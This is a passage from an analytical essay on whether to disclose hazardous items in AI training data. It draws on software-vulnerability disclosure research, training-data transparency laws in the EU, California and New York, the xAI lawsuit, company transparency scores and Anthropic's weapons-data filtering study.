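Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it and tends to lower C₀. A patch raises θ as people install it but may also lower C₀, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger.

The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They checked it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44. Two methods of estimating the effects gave different results, shown here in attacks per computer per day.

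| Method | Effect of publishing a flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes from one period to the next | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression that allows for fixed differences between flaws | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The larger estimates appear to contain an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publishing a flaw adds about 0.25 attacks a day, which is less than the stated standard error of 0.33, and patching has almost no effect. Another regression, which allowed for the time since publication and patching, found that a patch prevented about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to reconcile with the honeypot data, which averaged less than one attack a day for each flaw. All the methods suggest that publication increased attacks,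 but the study doesn't give a reliable figure for the increase.

Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws published with one. They conclude that patches helped attackers develop their tools, although the two groups contained different flaws. The honeypots also recorded attacks on unpublished flaws, so secrecy gave only partial protection. The researchers note that they counted attempts rather than damage, and that honeypots probably attract too many simple attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

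*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) studied 960 working companies instead of decoys. It used 2.4 billion alerts from their intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more firms than limited disclosure did. The total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. An earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), reported a slight increase in reach and slightly fewer attacks overall.

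The effect was stronger when finders reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when defenders have to divide their attention. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), a summary for the London School of Economics, they explain that attacks ended earlier because full disclosure also made defenders act faster, and attackers moved on to other flaws once their attacks stopped working. For this reason, they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

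Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, examined a practice close to managed access, in which some brokers pay finders for flaws and share the information with the software's maker and paying subscribers before publication. Of the 13,249 flaws in the study, 345 came through such brokers. Attackers were as likely to use brokered flaws as other flaws, but started later and set off fewer alerts. In the journal version, the risk of exploitation was also lower for brokered flaws. Part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves, because security professionals discover some of the other flaws only after attackers have begun using them.

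The brokers' system could also reveal unpublished flaws. Subscribers received rules for detecting attacks on these flaws, and anyone who reverse-engineered a rule could learn what the flaw was. A published data filter creates the same problem, since it has to contain some description of what it catches.

Publishing a working attack tool is riskier than publishing a description. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, produced with the security company Kenna, found that exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier when somebody released attack code before a patch existed. Flaws that interest attackers may also interest the people who write such code, so the code may not account for all 98 days. The researchers found little evidence that releasing the code helped defenders detect attacks sooner, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers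 gain a massive head start*.

### From publication to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of how quickly attackers use a flaw vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* describes the Zero Day Clock, a website on which the average delay fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The site exaggerates the change because it counts only flaws that attackers have used, and a flaw published in 2026 can't yet have a recorded delay of a year. Slower cases will raise the 2026 average as they are recorded.

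The security company VulnCheck found a smaller change. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.4% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.9% in 2025, so at least some attackers already knew about those flaws when they were published.

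Attackers still exploit very few published vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Its count of 127 exploited flaws in 2025 equals about 0.26% of that year's records, so the chance that attackers will use any particular flaw doesn't seem to have risen, though attackers have had less time to exploit the newest ones.

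The number of exploited flaws rose to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's averages imply that the number of flaws attackers began using only after disclosure rose from about three a month to six or seven. Google raises the possibility that attackers are using language models to analyse patches and announcements.

AI tools also find flaws for defenders, and some of these flaws are unusually useful to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI discovery let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google says this is because defenders point these tools at sensitive systems. An AI research agent found one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting that flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

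An AI agent may not need a published record to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw well before the public patch, when the developer knew only roughly what it concerned. This is the clearest example so far of an attention hazard leading directly to a usable result, but it is a single anecdote and does not show how often agents following a rumour would find nothing.

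### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge when lessons from software apply elsewhere. The paper followed OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, while critics said that attackers could build their own model and that defenders needed to study the real one.

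Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments depend on facts that differ between fields. Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it, can't understand it or lack the other resources needed to apply it. The same factors affect how much publication helps defenders. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how much it costs to spread.

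Attackers gain most when they are capable enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while a scientific insight helps experts who narrowly missed it. For hazard labels, the zone contains people who could use a dangerous document, or train a model on a collection of them, but could not find such documents in a large corpus. A state laboratory with its own specialists could probably find them without the labels.

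Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common reason for publishing, that somebody else would soon release the same thing, because every research group could give it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. A developer who publishes a list of hazardous documents because a rival is about to do so fails that test.

Software does well under this framework because makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Even so, owners are slow to install patches. The security company Qualys estimated that 33% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched 21 days after disclosure and 12% after 90 days, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

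Locks fare much worse than software when their weaknesses are published. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and there was no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are more like the lock problem than like software vulnerabilities. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they consider only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

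### Applying the framework to training data

Shevlane and Dafoe don't discuss hazard labels, but their questions show how a labelled document in a copied dataset differs from a software flaw.

| Question | Software flaw | Hazardous document in a copied dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often, and some are using it before publication | Yes, at the cost of building a similar filter |
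| What else do they need? | Working attack code and an unpatched target | The skill to use the document, or the computing power to train a model on it |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | A cleaned version for future use |
| Whose copy must change? | The potential victim's | The attacker's |

The last row matters most. In the model by Arora and colleagues, patching discourages attacks because the attacker needs somebody else's unpatched computer. A person searching a dataset needs only their own copy, and won't delete the documents they are looking for. If every other user cleans their copy, θ rises, but the searcher can still gain just as much. The label still lowers C₀, the effort needed to get started.

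Likewise, the developer of an open-weight model can clean the data and train a successor, but people who have downloaded the old weights can keep using them. The cleaned data protects against misuse of future models, which may matter more if those models are much more capable. It reduces the risk from the old model only as that model becomes too outdated to be worth misusing.

Mitra and Ransbotham's most reassuring result therefore doesn't apply to hazard labels. Full disclosure left the total number of attacks about the same because defenders closed the flaws and attackers gave up. If nobody can close off the labelled documents, publishing the labels could start misuse earlier without ending it earlier. The low rate of exploitation is also a poor guide to the risk from labels, because attackers with thousands of flaws available can ignore almost all of them and still do great damage with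 a few.

The finding that attackers learn from patches probably applies to datasets, since anyone can compare a cleaned dataset with the old one. The warning about ready-made attack code probably applies too. The nearest equivalent is a sorted collection of hazardous text that someone can train on immediately, which deserves more caution than a general description of what a filter removes. The anecdote about rumours suggests that vague descriptions may also become less safe as AI agents get better at searching, although an agent would still learn very little from an exclusion notice as broad as Evo 2's.

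Some dataset problems are much closer to software flaws. If an attacker has planted false images to corrupt models, the victim is whoever trains on the dataset. They can patch the flaw by deleting the images from their copy, so publishing a precise list of the images helps far more than it harms. Links to illegal images are an intermediate case, because deleting an image at its host disables the link in every copy of the dataset but doesn't remove copies of the image that people have already saved.

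Researchers could also borrow the honeypot technique from computer security. They could set up harmless pages, add links to them to a public list, and mark a random half of those links as unsafe. Comparing the visits to each half would show whether the marks attract people, although auditors and automated downloaders would visit too. This wouldn't work for a text corpus, because people search their own copies offline, where nobody can see what they read.

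### Early notice to dataset maintainers

The software studies partly support LAION's complaint that Stanford should have warned it first, because publication speeds up attacks and does more harm when no fix is ready. A maintainer who is warned early can stop distributing the dataset, ask hosts to remove illegal material and prepare a cleaned version that doesn't expose the removed items. The finder can warn the makers of derived datasets at the same time.

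A 90-day deadline would be too long if the dataset stayed online. At the rate people downloaded part of LAION's cleaned release in April 2026, a dataset would be downloaded about 36,000 times in 90 days. Software makers need that long because customers depend on the program and have no replacement until the patch is ready. A dataset's maintainer can suspend downloads within hours and clean the data afterwards. A reasonable rule would give the maintainer a few days to suspend downloads, then more time to clean the data before the finder publishes anything that identifies items. An unexplained suspension might start rumours, but nobody could download a new copy from the maintainer.

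The deadline should still be firm. One user who reported a suspicious LAION entry waited seven months for an answer, and software makers act faster under public pressure. People who report software flaws and get no reply can turn to a coordinating body such as CERT, which passes reports to makers and issues public warnings. A similar body for datasets would need legal authority to handle reports of illegal material. It would also need maintainers' contact details, which the maintenance section of a datasheet could supply. If the maintainer did nothing by the deadline, the finder could publish the kind of problem and the number of items affected. That would warn users and put pressure on the maintainer without listing the items for people looking for them.

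## Training-data disclosure laws, and what developers may leave out

Anyone could inspect LAION's links, but most commercial developers keep their training data private. Outsiders depend on what these developers publish to learn what the data contained and what was filtered out. The European Union has required a public summary of training data since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Neither requires developers to identify hazardous items, so the summaries should be of little use to someone looking for those items. They also do little to help an outsider check a company's claim that it removed dangerous material.

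### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect, contains the form that providers fill in. A provider must post the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model by the day the model goes on the European market.

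The form covers every stage of training but requires little precision. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The provider names and links to a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. For material scraped from the web, the provider lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, the provider states only that licences exist and whether they cover text, images or something else.

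The only compulsory question about removing harmful material concerns illegal content. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Providers give a general description of their measures, "such as blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers", and may leave out trade secrets and details of their internal practices. LAION's comparison with lists of known abuse images would clearly belong in this answer. The question mostly doesn't cover a filter for weapons-related biology, because nearly all the papers and web pages it removes are legal. Providers can describe such a filter in a later, optional box for other information.

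Other parts of the form make a safety filter harder to detect. Providers report the size of their data after filtering, so readers can't work out how much the filter removed. The section on synthetic data excludes metadata that an AI model adds to existing text. A developer who used Maini and colleagues' method would therefore report the model-written lessons and refusals, but not the harm scores.

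The answer to one question might still reveal a filter. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach to selecting those parts". Removing hazardous documents is arguably part of that approach. But the provider could answer only that it chose good-quality text, and nobody outside the company would know that the answer was incomplete.

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, but not from filing this summary. Someone who changes an existing model enough to become a provider reports only the data used for the change. Because the 3% threshold is relative, small projects may have to be more specific than large ones. A group that retrained a model on a single public dataset would have to name and link to the dataset, while a large company could describe the same dataset in general terms. If the dataset were a collection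 of hazardous text, the small group's summary would lead readers to it. The Commission's notice protects trade secrets but includes no exception for public safety.

The list of domains carries much less risk. It names the websites that supplied the most text, which are unlikely to be obscure. Readers can infer little from a site's absence, because the provider may have blocked the site for safety reasons or taken too little text from it to list.

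### California's AB 2013

California's law covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and are offered to people in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 points, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law's text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

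Two of the points could reveal something about hazard metadata. A developer must disclose whether it did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", and for what purpose. It must also describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset. A company that filtered out weapons material should therefore say that it cleaned its data and why, and one that trained a model on hazard tags should say that the data had them.

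In this respect, AB 2013 goes further than the European form, which doesn't clearly require any mention of a filter for legal but hazardous text. But it still requires little detail, and a developer could probably comply by saying that it removed harmful content to make the model safer. That is less informative than the exclusion notice for Evo 2, which at least named a class of viruses. The requirement also applies only to cleaning "by the developer", so a company that downloads a public corpus need not mention a filter that someone else had already applied.

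The law has no exemption for open-source developers. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It applies to individuals as well as companies, and to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by further training. A hobbyist who retrains an open-weight model and offers it to the public seems to have the same duty as the company that built it. Compliance should be easy for a project like EleutherAI's, which has published its original corpora and far more about its filter than the law requires.

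Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level", provide a way to check compliance or address trade secrets. A developer can therefore leave out a great deal by writing in general terms, but the law gives it no explicit right to withhold a fact that one of the 12 points covers.

### The lawsuit over trade secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in late December 2025, days before the state's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013) took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), xAI's two main constitutional arguments are that forcing it to disclose trade secrets would take its property,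 and that the state can't force it to speak. xAI also argues that the law is too vague, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, deciding only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional.

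According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But a company has to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, and xAI had not done so. For instance, it had not claimed that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Similarly, a company that refuses to describe a filter on safety grounds could reasonably be required to say what kind of detail would be dangerous and why.

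xAI asked a federal appeals court in May to overturn the decision, as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief on 22 July that took the side of transparency. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says that large technology companies control access to information about how they build their systems, and that disclosure laws can weaken this control. The appeal was the latest public stage of the case by that date, and the law remained in force.

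### Redactions in the frontier-AI laws

California and New York also have laws for the largest AI developers, and these do allow omissions for safety. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a short transparency report for each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

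A developer may redact these documents where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original text for five years and "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", since a full explanation could reveal the protected information.

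New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction clause almost word for word.

| | EU summary | AB 2013 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
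| Who publishes | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Developers of very large models |
| Training data | Main sources and broad size | High-level summary | Not required |
| Safety filtering | Removal of illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Only as part of a description of risk reduction |
| Accepted reasons for omission | Trade secrets and confidential business information | None stated | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
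| Explanation of omissions | Only for missing information about older models | Not required | Required, as far as safety or secrecy permits |

The laws that require developers to disclose information about training data contain no safety exemption. Such exemptions appear only in other laws, which do not require a summary of training data. This rarely causes a conflict in practice, because the European and Californian summaries are too general to expose a hazardous document. The two kinds of law overlap if a large developer relies on filtering training data to reduce a catastrophic risk, because it would then have to describe the filter in its framework, though it could redact the details.

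Few of the projects discussed so far would come under the frontier laws. A common estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter for each token. EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on 550 billion tokens, would have needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

operations, which is more than 4,000 times below the threshold. A small open-weight model trained on hazardous data would be even further below it.

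### Who can check a redaction

Where a framework is redacted, readers see only the developer's explanation. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the removed text, but its publication rules do not require the developer to show it to anyone. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a made-up safety reason for a redaction might count as one. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an official would need some reason to investigate, such as a report from an employee who had seen the original.

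An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gave officials more access. It let developers redact their safety documents to protect public safety and trade secrets. But they had to make the unredacted documents available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The earlier version also called for an annual independent audit. The amended redaction clause only requires developers to keep the originals for five years, so they decide what to remove without routine review.

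In Europe, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. The Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work, and it can object to a blank field without checking whether a description of a filter is true.

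### Confidential filings instead of public detail

SB 53 also sets up a confidential channel through which large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI models. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the filings are exempt from public-records requests. Lawmakers could create a similar channel for data filters. A developer would file the categories it removed, its classifier and a sample of the removed documents, and an official could examine them without giving a list to people looking for hazardous material.

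A confidential filing with an official would be much better than having nobody check. It would also suit companies that fear losing a trade secret, since competitors would not see the filing. The official would need specialists who could judge, for example, whether a filter had removed ordinary vaccine research. An emergency-management agency may not employ any, though it could hire outside reviewers under the same duty of secrecy. A collection of filters from every large developer would also attract thieves.

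Confidential review can't fully replace public scrutiny. Without being asked, outsiders found the abuse images behind LAION's links, the bias in public word lists and the flaws in WMDP's questions. Under confidential review, a regulator would have chosen a few reviewers in advance, and other developers could not have learned from the mistakes those reviewers found. Public summaries of confidential reports can also omit a lot of information. From 2027, the office will publish an annual account of California's incident reports, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, so readers may not be able to tell which company had which problem.

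A regulator could reduce this loss by publishing a short finding on each redaction. For example, it could confirm that reviewers had read the missing text, agreed that releasing it would endanger the public, and found the published summary accurate. Readers would learn nothing about individual documents, but they would have a better reason to trust the company than its own word.

The European Commission also recommends that website owners be able to ask whether a provider used their site if it is not on the provider's list of domains. This lets the provider answer a narrow question without publishing a long list. Participation is voluntary and meant for people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders. A similar service could tell an approved researcher whether a filter had removed a particular paper. As with DNA screening, the provider would have to limit the number of questions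 so that nobody could rebuild the removal list.

### What companies publish about their data

Companies responded differently to the two disclosure laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have posted summaries to comply with California's AB 2013, according to LawAI. By March 2026, however, Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summaries published by leading developers under the European duty. Timing may explain some of the difference. European officials could not yet enforce the duty in March, and companies had until 2027 to report on older models, while California gave no extra time for systems released since 2022. Penalties do not explain the difference, since they are large in Europe and the text of AB 2013 contains none.

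The best comparison of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty of these concern data, including its sources and size, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether another team could replicate it. Three cover the methods the developer used to process the data, the purpose of each method and how the developer carried it out. A company that described a weapons filter properly would earn credit under all three.

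Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training data among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque.

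Some of the fall reflects stricter scoring. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several others harder to satisfy. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

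Developers that release a model's weights are not always open about its data. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged 81 points overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are more influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. The type of customer made a clearer difference. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models, including data. This may be because business customers demand the information before they buy.

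### Anthropic's account of its weapons filter

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed company accounts of a safety filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harm and removed those with high scores. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair were trained on the same number of examples, so that the filtered one would not be at a disadvantage from having less data.

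On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, and the researchers measured the fall against that baseline:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was small to begin with, and the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the filter probably removed between 22% and 44% of the advantage. It caused no significant loss on the general tests they used.

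The same calculation gives a reduction of about 42% for EleutherAI's strong filter and 50% for its weak one. The models and questions differed, so the comparison does not show that EleutherAI had the better filter. But EleutherAI disclosed how much text its filters removed, so readers can judge whether the result was worth losing that text. Chen and colleagues do not say how much text they removed or whether Anthropic used the filter for any product, and they describe their models only as medium-sized.

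It is also hard to tell how much hazardous text the filter missed. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had a language model answer WMDP's questions and tested their classifiers on the answers, treating them as harmful documents. This test was a poor guide to real data. The classifier that did best on it was part of a filter that slightly increased the model's score on the harmful questions. The researchers reported that failure, and other developers can learn from it without knowing what any removed document contained. The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove, but they reported no error rate.

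O'Brien and colleagues complain that companies don't say how well their filters work. Anthropic's account largely addresses that complaint, at least for one test, but gives much less detail about what the removed material contained. The company also leaves for future work whether someone could restore the lost knowledge through further training, a question that matters most for open-weight models.

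### Separating safety reasons from commercial and legal ones

A company may stay silent about its filter to keep hazardous material hard to find, to protect a valuable method, or to avoid giving evidence to people who could sue. The legal risk is substantial. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Companies seldom say which reason applies, but readers can consider what the missing information could have revealed.

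Safety is a weak reason for withholding the share of data that a filter removed. If the corpus and the list of removals are both private, knowing that the filter removed 5% does not help anyone find the removed material. The same is true of test scores from before and after filtering, and usually of a broad category such as "information about chemical weapons". A trained classifier, however, could be run on public web pages to find hazardous material. Safety is therefore a plausible reason for keeping the classifier private, although it may also be valuable to competitors.

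A company's disclosures on other subjects also help readers judge whether safety explains what it withholds. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in the index for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Stanford CRFM does not examine their motives. But if a company won't disclose the languages in its data or who supplied it, the danger of weapons information is unlikely to explain why it says little about its filter. Safety is a much more believable reason for withholding a classifier when a company publishes almost everything else. IBM's high score shows that a developer can disclose a great deal, though IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it may have less information that would be dangerous to publish.

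Companies could also show that they are withholding details for safety by accepting confidential review. Showing the details only to a few reviewers bound to confidentiality removes most of the danger that a searcher would misuse them. A company protecting a trade secret might accept such a review too, with stronger terms to keep out competitors. A company that fears a lawsuit would have more reason to refuse, because an official who saw evidence of illegal copying might have to act on it. But a company may also refuse because it doubts that the reviewers can keep the material secure, so refusal does not prove a legal motive.

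Reviewers could borrow a test from SB 53 to judge redactions. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information in a model's output if people can get substantially the same information from a source other than another AI model. Reviewers would similarly ask how much effort the missing text would save a searcher. Public safety would rarely justify removing a category or method that a searcher could find in published research. The test would need an exception for attention hazards, such as a company's list of the most dangerous public documents.

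If a contract prevents a company from disclosing something, Wan and colleagues generally still award the point in the index, as long as the company is clear about the obligation. They could treat a specific safety reason the same way. But the other party to a contract could contradict a false claim, while a safety reason may rest only on the company's own judgement. The point would therefore be worth awarding only if someone outside the company had seen the withheld material and agreed with the reason.
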